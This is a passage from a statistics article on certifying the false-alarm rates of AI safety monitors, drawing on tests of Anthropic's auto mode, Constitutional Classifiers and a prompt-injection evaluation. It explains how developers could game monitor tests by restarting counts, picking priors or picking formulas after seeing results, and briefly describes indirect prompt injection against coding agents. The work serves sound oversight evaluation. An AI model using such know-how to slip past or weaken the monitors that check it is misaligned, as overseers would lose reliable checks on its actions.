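Restarting the count after an alarm weakens the test more than extending it does. Suppose an alarm appears at session 140, and the developer adjusts the monitor's prompt and restarts the count. If the true rate is still 1%, each new attempt has a 4.95% chance of passing. Mandap and colleagues note that K independent tries, each with a chance α of wrongly succeeding, give at least one wrong success with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ. This is the same formula that converts a per-call rate into a session rate. With α at 4.95%, five attempts give a 22% chance of a pass, and 14 give slightly more than half. Failed attempts are short because each ends at its first alarm, so a developer can make many.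 If the tester accepts any unbroken run of 299 clean sessions within a total of 1,000, a monitor with a true rate of 1% passes 37% of the time. The 4.95% in Chang's table applies only when the run begins with the first session.

A fix that works gives the monitor a new, lower false-alarm rate, which the old alarms don't measure. The developer may test the repaired monitor afresh, but only on new sessions, because the sessions that exposed the fault will probably give a clean result whether or not the fix helps elsewhere. A developer who tests many versions will eventually pass a bad one by luck, so the number of attempts still matters. One remedy is to set that number in advance and divide the 5% chance of error among the attempts. With five attempts, each would have to succeed at 99% confidence, which takes 459 clean sessions instead of 299. The report should also list the versions that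 failed. Confidence sequences are another option, and they remain valid however often the tester looks at the results.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution and updates it with the results. The prior for a rate is usually a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act roughly as counts of earlier sessions with and without an alarm. After k alarms in n sessions, the updated distribution has parameters a + k and b + n − k, and the developer reports the rate below which 95% of its probability lies.

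The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean sessions it gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1), or 0.99% for the invented test, almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is another standard choice for someone who claims no prior knowledge. It puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, and its bound is about 1.9/n, or 0.64%, which is about a third lower than the bound from the uniform prior.

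The prior matters so much here because there are no alarms to outweigh it. The updated first parameter is a + k, so with 20 alarms the two priors would give nearly equal values, 21 and 20.5, but with no alarms they give 1 and 0.5. Clean sessions make high rates implausible, but 300 sessions would almost certainly be clean whether the rate was one in 10,000 or one in a million, so the relative plausibility of those two rates depends on the prior. Winkler and colleagues point out that choosing a small enough value of a brings the bound as close to zero as one likes.

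They think neutral priors are a poor choice anyway, because both of these put half their probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes of a dye or a screening test. They recommend basing the prior on what is known. For the new dye, they suppose a prior with an average risk equal to the old dye's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three. Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that the new dye resembles the old one.

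A developer could do the same with the record of an earlier version of the monitor, but the developer also wants the monitor to pass and could choose a prior that makes passing easier. Even with the Jeffreys prior, the developer could claim a rate of at most 1% after about 190 sessions with no false alarm, and a monitor with a true rate of 1% would pass that test nearly 15% of the time. The one-sided confidence bound is better for a claim that outsiders are supposed to trust, because its error rate doesn't depend on a prior.

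The Bayesian estimate is more useful for judging a particular alarm. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a blood test for a genetic disorder that affects about one newborn in 250,000. The first 13,000 babies all tested negative, and then Smith's daughter Casey tested positive. The chance that she had the disorder was 100% if the false-positive rate was zero and 1.7% if it was at the rule-of-three bound, and neither figure helped her parents much. A prior based on talks with the test's developers gave an estimated rate of one in 14,000, which made the chance 5.3%. Two other priors gave rates of one in 2,300 and one in 30,000. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

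Operators face the same problem when a monitor with a clean test record raises its first alarm. In the invented service, one session in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of those. If the operator uses the upper bound of 1% as the false-alarm rate, 7% of alarms would be real. Using the average rate under the uniform prior, 0.33%, raises that share to 19%, and using the average under the Jeffreys prior raises it to about a third. A high estimate of the false-alarm rate is cautious when the operator is deciding whether to deploy the monitor, but it also makes each alarm look less credible, so a reviewer who relies on it may dismiss a real one.

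## Bounding the rate when some false alarms were seen

Now suppose the monitor raised false alarms in three of the 300 sessions in the invented test. The estimated false-alarm rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, and the developer needs an upper bound on the true rate. Several formulas give an upper bound, and with so few alarms their results differ enough that the choice of formula can decide whether a monitor passes.

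### The textbook interval

Introductory statistics courses usually teach one interval for a proportion. If p̂ = k/n is the estimated rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies from test to test. The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Statisticians call this the Wald interval.

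For three alarms in 300 sessions, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%, although a rate cannot be negative. With no alarms, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 0% alone, even though 300 sessions without an alarm don't prove that the rate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues show both faults on a real 20-question test of tool use, where some models' intervals extended outside 0–100% and others had zero width.

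Cutting the negative end off at zero doesn't fix the upper end, which is too low and is the end the developer relies on. The symmetric normal curve doesn't fit the skewed distribution of a rare event's count. The standard error also depends on the observed rate, so a test that happens to produce few alarms gives both a low estimate and a narrow margin. With the one-sided 95% multiplier of 1.645, one alarm in 300 sessions gives a bound of 0.88%, which is lower than the exact bound of 0.99% for 300 sessions with no alarms.

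If the monitor's true false-alarm rate is 1%, 4.9% of such tests produce no false alarms and 14.9% produce one. The textbook bound is below 1% in both cases, so it covers the true rate in only about 80% of tests instead of the intended 95%. A monitor whose rate is slightly above the 1% tolerance would pass about one test in five, although the developer meant to allow one in twenty.

A larger test does not always bring coverage closer to 95%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because one alarm in 591 trials gives an upper end of 0.5006%, just above the true rate, while one alarm in 592 gives 0.4997%, just below it. About 15% of tests of this size produce exactly one alarm, and at 592 trials the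 interval misses the true rate in all of them. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 trials and falls to 85.2% at 954.

Textbooks attach conditions to the interval because it is unreliable for rare events. In the 11 popular texts that Brown and colleagues examined, a common condition was that the expected numbers of events and non-events should both be at least 5 or 10. A developer can't check this, since the expected number of alarms depends on the unknown true rate. Even when at least ten alarms are expected, coverage can be as low as about 90.5% in very large tests.

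The bootstrap, another popular method, has a similar weakness. It repeatedly resamples the observed sessions, with replacement, and measures how much the estimated rate varies across the resamples. If no observed session has an alarm, no resampled session can have one either, so the interval again has zero width. With three alarms in 300 sessions, the bootstrap's one-sided 95% bound is 2.0%, well below the exact bound of 2.6%.

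### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It still uses the normal curve, but takes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. If the true rate were p, the standard error of the estimate would be √(p(1 − p)/n). The score test keeps p as a plausible value if the estimate lies within z of these standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

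where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The interval consists of every rate that the test keeps, which is what statisticians mean by inverting a test. Its two ends are the rates at which the two sides are equal. Squaring both sides, multiplying by n and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n = 0

The usual formula for a quadratic then gives both ends:

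p = [k + z²/2 ± z · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

For three alarms in 300 sessions, the interval is (4.92 ± 3.89) ÷ 303.84, or 0.34% to 2.90%. Neither end can be negative. The middle of the interval is 1.62%, above the observed 1%, because the formula in effect adds about two alarms and two silent sessions (z²/2 of each) to the data. With no alarms, the upper end is z² ÷ (n + z²), so the interval does not shrink to a single point. A developer who wants only an upper bound sets z to 1.645 and uses the plus sign, which gives 2.48%.

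### The exact bound

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the exact interval in 1934. They also inverted a test, but with binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The one-sided upper bound is the rate at which a result as low as the one observed has a probability of exactly 5%:

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05

With k = 0, this is the equation behind the rule of three. With three alarms, it has four terms on the left and no simple solution, but it is easy to solve by computer.

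Imagine that each of the n sessions draws a random number between 0 and 1, and sets off the monitor if its number is at most p. More than k sessions set it off exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the numbers is at most p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. So k or fewer alarms have a probability of 5% at the rate below which 95% of this distribution lies:

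upper bound = 95% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 297) returns the bound for the invented test, 2.56%. The two-sided exact interval runs from the 2.5% point of Beta(k, n − k + 1) to the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which here is 0.21% to 2.89%.

When alarms are rare, a developer can do without the computer. The number of alarms then nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, which depends only on the expected number λ = np. The equation becomes

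e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + … + λᵏ/k!) = 0.05

and the bound is λ/n. Each number of alarms therefore has its own version of the rule of three:

| False alarms | Exact 95% bound | Wilson | Textbook | Exact bound for 300 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2.7/n | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.5/n | 2.6/n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.0/n | 4.3/n | 2.1% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.5/n | 5.8/n | 2.6% |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 8.9/n | 7.3/n | 3.0% |
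| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.3/n | 8.7/n | 3.5% |

All the bounds in the table are one-sided. The first alarm raises the exact bound by 1.7/n and the fifth by 1.4/n. The number of sessions needed is the value in the exact column divided by the tolerance. With five alarms and a tolerance of 1%, for example, it is 10.5 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,050 sessions.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian bound also uses a beta distribution. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(k + a, n − k + b).

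Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, discusses how close the Bayesian bound is to the exact one. The exact upper bound equals the Bayesian bound with a = 1 and b = 0, which amounts to starting with one false alarm and no clean sessions. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, adds one clean session, which hardly changes the bound when there are 300 sessions.

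For three alarms in the invented test, the methods give these results:

| Method | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.13% to 2.13% | 1.94% |
| Wilson | 0.34% to 2.90% | 2.48% |
| Exact | 0.21% to 2.89% | 2.56% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.36% to 2.88% | 2.56% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.28% to 2.64% | 2.33% |

All five bounds are far above the 1% tolerance, so this monitor fails whichever one the developer uses. With a tolerance of 2.5%, it would pass under the textbook, Wilson and Jeffreys bounds and fail under the other two. A developer who chooses the formula after seeing the count can choose one that gives the result they want, so the choice of formula belongs in the test plan, along with the tolerance and the number of sessions.

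### Auto mode's 0.4%

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode's full pipeline, or about 40 false alarms in 10,000 tool calls. If the calls were independent, the Wilson and exact intervals would both be 0.29% to 0.54%, and the textbook interval would be close, at 0.28% to 0.52%.

The methods agree because there are 40 alarms. The number of calls, 10,000, matters little, since three alarms in 10,000 calls would leave the same relative disagreement as three in 300. The precision of the estimate also depends mainly on the number of alarms. With three alarms, the exact one-sided bound is 2.6 times the estimated rate. With 40, it is 1.3 times the estimate, or 0.52%. Wu and colleagues observed four blocks in 102 harmless tasks, which gives an exact bound of 8.7%, or 2.2 times the estimate.

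Anthropic's figure of 0.4% is rounded, so the number of alarms could be anywhere from 35 to 44. The exact bound would be 0.46% with 35 alarms and 0.57% with 44. An operator with a tolerance of 0.5% per call would need the actual count to know whether the test had met it.

A small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate per call leads to a large uncertainty in the chance of a false alarm per session. For a session of 100 independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% at the published rate, but about 25% or 42% at the ends of the Wilson interval. Calls from the same session or the same employee are probably not independent, in which case the real interval is wider.

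### Wilson or exact

Statisticians disagree about the exact interval. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues reached much the same view by simulating tests of 3 to 100 questions, with independent results and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The bootstrap and textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than they should, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as stated at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these two, and both are easy to compute.

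This is good advice for reporting a model's accuracy, but the simulations provide little evidence about rare false alarms. When true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only about one in a hundred is below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations at fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% success rate is equivalent to a 5% false-alarm rate, which is five times the tolerance in the invented test. None of their tests had more than 100 questions.

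Average coverage is also the wrong standard for deciding whether a monitor passes. The Wilson interval has excellent coverage when averaged over all possible true rates, but its coverage is above 95% at some rates and below 95% at others. A developer who certifies a monitor needs protection when the true rate is slightly above the tolerance, and good coverage at 30% or 60% doesn't make up for poor coverage there.

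At low rates, the Wilson bound can cover the true rate less than 95% of the time. With no alarms in n sessions, its one-sided 95% bound is about 2.7/n, compared with 3.0/n for the exact bound. If the true rate is just above 2.7/n, a test has a 6.7% chance of producing no alarms and therefore a bound that is too low, so coverage is about 93%. A developer using the Wilson bound could claim a rate of at most 1% after 268 sessions without a false alarm, while the exact bound requires 299. A monitor with a true rate of 1% would pass the shorter test 6.8% of the time.

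The shortfall depends on the confidence level. At 97.5% one-sided, the Wilson bound for a test with no false alarms is 3.8/n and the exact bound is 3.7/n, so the Wilson bound is more conservative. Brown and colleagues describe a much deeper dip in the two-sided Wilson interval, whose coverage falls to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/n. This dip doesn't affect upper bounds on the rate, because it occurs when a single alarm pushes the interval's lower end above the true rate.

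The Jeffreys bound falls further short of its stated confidence level. Three alarms in 300 sessions give a bound of 2.33%. If the true rate is just above that, about 8% of 300-session tests will produce three alarms or fewer and give a bound that is too low. The Jeffreys interval is also too short when there are no alarms, so Brown and colleagues offer a modified version that uses the exact upper limit in that case.

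The exact bound is the natural choice for a claim of "at most p0 with 95% confidence". Agresti and Min (2001) note in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* that the traditional definition of a confidence interval requires coverage of at least the stated level at every value of the true rate. The exact bound meets this requirement, unlike the Wilson bound. Thulin adds that some regulators insist on exact intervals, and that exact calculations are worth making because the binomial distribution often describes the data accurately. The binomial argument is weaker for agent sessions, which may be correlated, but correlation makes the Wilson bound less reliable too.

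The complaint about waste also applies mostly to two-sided intervals. Other exact methods produce shorter two-sided intervals, though Thulin notes that they can behave oddly. One can give a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% interval for the same data, and others can give intervals that split into separate pieces. A one-sided bound that rises with the number of alarms cannot be lower than the exact bound without breaking the guarantee for some true rate. Suppose a developer replaced the exact bound for three alarms with a lower figure, and used figures no higher than that for zero, one or two alarms. If the true rate lay between the new figure and the exact bound, every test with three alarms or fewer would give a bound that was too low. By the definition of the exact bound, this would happen in more than 5% of tests.

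The guarantee also raises the bound and the number of sessions needed only slightly. In the table of multiples, the exact bound exceeds Wilson's by 0.2/n to 0.3/n in every row, which is less than one more alarm would add to the observed rate. To support a tolerance of 1%, the exact method needs 31 more sessions than Wilson's if there are no alarms (299 instead of 268) and 25 more if there are five (1,049 instead of 1,024). The difference is larger for a narrow two-sided interval. Thulin calculates that an exact 95% interval with an expected width of five percentage points takes 329 trials when the true rate is 5%, while the textbook formula would suggest about 292.

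A developer comparing prompts or plotting weekly rates can use the Wilson interval, since nobody is relying on a guarantee and it is good enough if the interval misses the true rate about 5% of the time on average. Once there are dozens of alarms, the two methods will seldom lead to different decisions.

### "Not statistically significant"

Some developers report a comparison instead of a bound. In February 2025, Anthropic published results for its first *Constitutional Classifiers*, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

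A reader might take this to mean that the classifiers caused practically no extra refusals. But "not significant" means only that the data were compatible with no rise at all, and they may have been compatible with a large one too. How large depends on how often Claude refuses without the classifiers and on whether both versions answered the same conversations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude refused 1.5% of one sample of 5,000 conversations without the classifiers and 1.88% of a separate sample of 5,000 with them. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.26 points, so a rise of 0.38 would not be significant. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rise would be about 0.8 points, more than twice the observed figure. (The normal approximation is adequate here because each sample contains at least 75 refusals.)

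An operator who could tolerate a rise of at most 0.5 points would have no grounds for accepting these classifiers, even though the test found no significant harm. A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no rise and is used to look for evidence against it. To show that the rise is small, a developer has to start by assuming that it exceeds the tolerance, then collect enough data to reject that assumption.

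Relying on non-significance also favors small tests, because a smaller test can miss a larger rise. With only 500 conversations in each sample, even a doubling of the refusal rate from 1.5% to 3% would not be significant. An upper bound, by contrast, gets higher as the test gets smaller.

A developer can get a tighter bound by running the classifiers on a single set of harmless conversations and counting the ones they block. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate over 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers had blocked 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and the conversations were independent, the exact bound on the false-alarm rate would be 0.56%.

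## Why correlated turns, trials and sessions weaken a bound

Every bound so far assumes independent units, but false alarms in conversations and agent runs tend to come in groups. This need not change the average false-alarm rate, but it makes the number of alarms vary more from one test to the next, so a test with no false alarms is weaker evidence that the rate is low.

### Where the correlation comes from

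If a monitor rereads the user's earlier messages at each step, as auto mode's classifier does, a phrase that raised its score once will probably raise it again. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier stops a reply, either by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it or by clearing the history. Without a reset, the refusals continue.

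The agent's reaction to a block also creates correlation, because its next attempt often serves the same goal. Suppose the monitor blocks the agent from deleting a temporary folder it created, because the monitor misclassifies the folder as the user's work. The agent may well try another command to delete it, and this retry is more likely to set off the monitor than an ordinary call.

An agent behaves differently from run to run, so developers may run one test scenario several times. This adds correlation because all the runs share the scenario's wording, files and tools. If the request contains a phrase that the monitor misclassifies, every run contains it.

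Users return with the same kind of work, so someone whose work resembles an attack may trigger false alarms in session after session, while most other users never see one. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that automated detection may mistake the work of developers and security professionals for misuse and reroute their requests to an older model.

Some conditions affect every session at once. Much of the prompt for the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is a fixed template that is the same for every user, and a company's sessions often share a model version and a system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post that cites release notes and user complaints, reports that on 9 July 2026 OpenAI shipped a new prompt for the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer began flagging ordinary pushes to private repositories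 as data theft, and OpenAI restored the old prompt on 13 July. The post gives no rates, but a test run during those four days would probably have given a very different result from one run a week earlier. News can have a similar effect. After a widely reported poisoning, many people may ask a chatbot about the same toxin on the same day.

### The intraclass correlation

A group of units that tend to share an outcome is a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two units in the same cluster. If an alarm counts as 1 and silence as 0, then

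ρ = (P(both units alarm) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the extra chance that two units of a cluster alarm together, compared with independent units. The denominator is the variance of a single outcome. If the units are independent, ρ is 0, and if all units in a cluster always share one outcome, ρ is 1. Rearranging the formula gives a version that is easier to picture:

P(second unit alarms, given that the first did) = p + ρ(1 − p)

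If the false-alarm rate is 1% and ρ is 0.05, a false alarm in one of a user's sessions raises the chance of a false alarm in another from 1% to about 6%.

*An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, an article about medical trials, defines ρ as the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. Suppose one user in six has a false-alarm rate of 6% and the rest have a rate of zero. The overall rate is then 1%, and ρ is about 0.05.

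In studies that assign whole groups of people to a treatment, most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Repeated runs of one agent task can be much more alike. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools. They found values of ρ from 0.304 to 0.774, though they measured success rather than false alarms.

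The value of 0.304 came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions, where only 6.6% of runs succeeded. By the formula above, if one run of a question succeeded, another run of it had a 35% chance of succeeding. Rare outcomes can therefore still be strongly correlated. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low ρ as a warning that the agent is inconsistent, but it helps someone computing a bound, because each further run adds more information.

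### The design effect

Clustering increases the variance of the estimated rate by a factor that depends only on ρ and the size of the clusters. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of one outcome, and take a cluster of m units. The variance of its total number of alarms is the sum of the m separate variances and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is ρv:

variance of the cluster's total = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

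If the clusters are independent of each other, their variances add up. A test of n units in n/m clusters then has a total with variance nv · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The estimated rate is this total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n²:

variance of the estimated rate = (v ÷ n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the n units were independent, the variance would be v ÷ n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent units that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones.

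The invented test has 6,000 turns in sessions of 20. If none of them sets off the monitor, the bound on the rate per turn depends on how strongly the turns of a session are correlated:

| ρ between turns of a session | Design effect | Effective number of turns | Bound per turn (rule of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 3,077 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 1,250 | 0.24% |
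| 0.5 | 10.5 | 571 | 0.53% |
| 1 | 20 | 300 | 1.0% |

The bounds in the last column are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of the estimate rather than the chance of seeing no alarms. Even a ρ of 0.05 reduces the effective number of turns by nearly half, because each turn is correlated with 19 others.

The derivation allows some pairs to be more correlated than others, since ρ can be the average over all pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026) points out in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a common model, which gives each cluster its own random shift, assumes equal covariance within a cluster. That assumption is doubtful for a long session, where turn 4 probably resembles turn 5 more than turn 90. If the correlation is 0.2 between all pairs of turns in a 100-turn session, the design effect is 20.8, but it never exceeds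 1.5 if the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring turns and is multiplied by 0.2 with each further step.

Real tests of language models show design effects of a similar size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors that allow for clustering with naive ones that don't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of this ratio, about 9.3, so the test's 9,622 questions carried as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88 and the design effect about 3.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Mandujano Reyes simulated tests with clusters of 8 to 24 questions and found average ratios between 1.4 and 2.1, or design effects of roughly 2 to 4.4.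 None of these figures is for false alarms, so a developer can't apply them to a monitor, but they show that the correction can be too large to ignore.

### When some users are much more active

Suppose 150 users each contribute exactly 20 sessions to a test, and the correlation ρ between sessions of the same user is 0.05. The design effect is then 1.95, so the 3,000 sessions count as about 1,540 independent sessions.

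In practice, some users are far more active than others. A user with m sessions contributes m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so doubling a user's sessions roughly quadruples the correlated pairs. For clusters of unequal size, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives

design effect = 1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

where m̄ is the average cluster size and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average. If the CV is 1.5, the design effect is 1 + (3.25 × 20 − 1) × 0.05, or 4.2, and the 3,000 sessions count as about 714.

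The CV would be 1.5 if 15 of the 150 users had 110 sessions each and the other 135 had 10 each. The 15 heavy users would supply 55% of the sessions. Users would average 20 sessions each, but a session picked at random would come from a user with 65 on average, which is the value of (CV² + 1)m̄ in the formula.

*Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records* reports CVs of 0.53 and 0.56 for the number of eligible patients per medical practice in two trials. With those values, the design effect in the example would be about 2.2 or 2.3. Use of a coding agent probably varies more, since some people run it all day and others try it once. A developer can calculate the CV from the logs before the test.

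The formula applies when every session has equal weight, a condition that *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* notes for the unequal-cluster adjustment. Changing the weights, even by dropping sessions, can increase the information in the sample. If the developer in the example kept only 10 sessions from each user, the design effect would fall to 1.45, and the remaining 1,500 sessions would count as about 1,030 independent sessions, compared with 714 for all 3,000. The developer would then be estimating the average user's false-alarm rate instead of the share of all harmless sessions with a false alarm. The two rates differ if heavy users do unusual work.

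### Conditions that every session shares

A common prompt or a day's news puts all the sessions of a test into one cluster. The cluster size m then equals n, and

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the number of sessions n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ. At a ρ of 0.001, 1,000 sessions count as about 500 independent ones, 10,000 as about 909 and 100,000 as about 990, and no number of sessions counts as more than 1,000. An operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1% needs 2,995 independent clean sessions, so a test run under one set of shared conditions with this ρ could never supply enough evidence.

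A correlation of 0.001 would be very hard to notice in the data. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, an alarm in one session would raise the chance of an alarm in another to only 1.1%. This much correlation arises if the rate for the whole service varies from day to day with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A test run on a single day measures that day's rate, and adding sessions only makes that measurement more exact.

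Spreading the test over several days reduces the design effect. If the developer collects 500 sessions on each of 20 days, and the days are independent, the design effect is 1.5 and the 10,000 sessions count as about 6,700 independent ones. The developer can't sample future versions of the model or the monitor's prompt, so the bound applies only to the versions tested.

Shared conditions also make the reviewers' workload less predictable. In the invented service with 10,000 sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, alarms overload the reviewers on roughly one day in nine if sessions are independent. If any two sessions on the same day have a correlation of 0.001, the average number of alarms stays the same, but they overload the reviewers on roughly one day in three.

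### Bunched alarms

An operator may also care whether alarms come close together, for example because auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row. If calls are independent and the false-alarm rate is 0.4% per call, the chance of false alarms on three particular calls in a row is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million.

Now suppose each false alarm gives the next call a 20% chance of another, because the agent retries something similar. (The 20% is invented, as Anthropic does not publish a figure.) The chance for three particular calls is then

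0.004 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00016

or about one in 6,000. With a 50% chance of a repeat, it would be one in 1,000.

If false alarms were independent, a harmless session of 100 calls would have about a one in 160,000 chance of at least one run of three false alarms. With the 20% chance of a repeat, and the overall rate still at 0.4% per call, the chance is about one in 80. A service with 10,000 such sessions a day would then wrongly stop about 125 a day, instead of one every two weeks or so.

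The share of sessions with any false alarm, by contrast, drops from 33% under independence to about 28%.

The false-alarm rate per call doesn't show whether one false alarm tends to follow another within a session. If a developer tests one call from each of 10,000 sessions, the calls may be independent and the bound on the rate per call correct, but the test can't measure how often false alarms follow one another. To measure that, the developer has to run whole sessions and let the agent respond to each denial as it would in service.

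### When correlation does no harm

Correlation within a cluster doesn't weaken the bound if the developer counts each cluster as one unit, as with the 300 sessions of the invented test, or takes only one unit from each cluster. In both cases m is 1, so the design effect is 1. The clusters must still be independent of each other.

Correlation can also be harmless when the claim covers only the clusters in the test. A published result with a count of zero shows the difference. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The company ran 72 scenarios 10 times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in the test. These were attacks, so the result doesn't measure false alarms, but the same arithmetic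 would apply to a monitor that raised no alarms on 72 harmless tasks run 10 times each.

A developer could use the result to make a claim about the average success rate over those 72 scenarios, or over scenarios of that kind in general. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for the choice of questions.

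For these 72 scenarios alone, the rule of three with n = 720 gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%, on the average success rate. This holds if the runs are independent given the scenario, meaning that one run's outcome doesn't affect another's once the scenario is fixed. The success rate pᵢ may differ between scenarios. The chance of no success in 720 attempts is the product of (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰ over all the scenarios. For a given average rate, this product is largest when all the rates are equal, as the binomial formula assumes, so differences between scenarios only make the bound more cautious.

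The average success rate can be low even when one scenario's rate is high. If one scenario had a success rate of 26%, all ten of its runs would fail about 5% of the time. If the other 71 scenarios had a rate of zero, the average would be only 0.36%, which is under the bound.

Attempts can also be dependent given the scenario. If the test software had stored the agent's first response to each scenario and reused it nine times, the 720 attempts would provide only 72 independent observations, and the bound would be about 4% even for the fixed set.

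For scenarios of that kind in general, the safe count is 72, because in the worst case each scenario either always succeeds or never does, and nine of its ten runs add no information. The bound is then 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%, ten times as high as for the fixed set. It is safe for any ρ, because ten failures in a row are never more likely than one. If ρ lay between 0.304 and 0.774, the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, the 720 attempts would count as roughly 193 to 90 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 1.6% to 3.3%. But ρ cannot be estimated from this test, because all 720 outcomes were the same.

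Even the 4% figure depends on the 72 scenarios being independent random draws from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. Attack scenarios are seldom sampled even roughly at random. Those in this test had been optimised against one earlier Claude model, and if several of them relied on the same trick, there would be fewer than 72 independent scenarios.

The same set of runs can therefore justify a count of 720 for one claim and only 72 for the other. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and others showing that the need to allow for clustering depends on how the units were sampled, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to settle it. Pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units has a name in ecology, pseudoreplication, and Didenko and colleagues credit Hurlbert with formalising the error. Mustahsan and colleagues give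 a standard error for an agent's accuracy that divides by the total number of runs, without saying that this is safe only for a fixed set of tasks. Later in the same article they give the variance that applies to tasks in general:

variance = σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (nT)

Here n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty is spread evenly, and the correlation ρ between answers to the same question is one third. Ten answers to one question then provide as much information as single answers to 2.5 different questions, and adding more answers can't raise that number above three.

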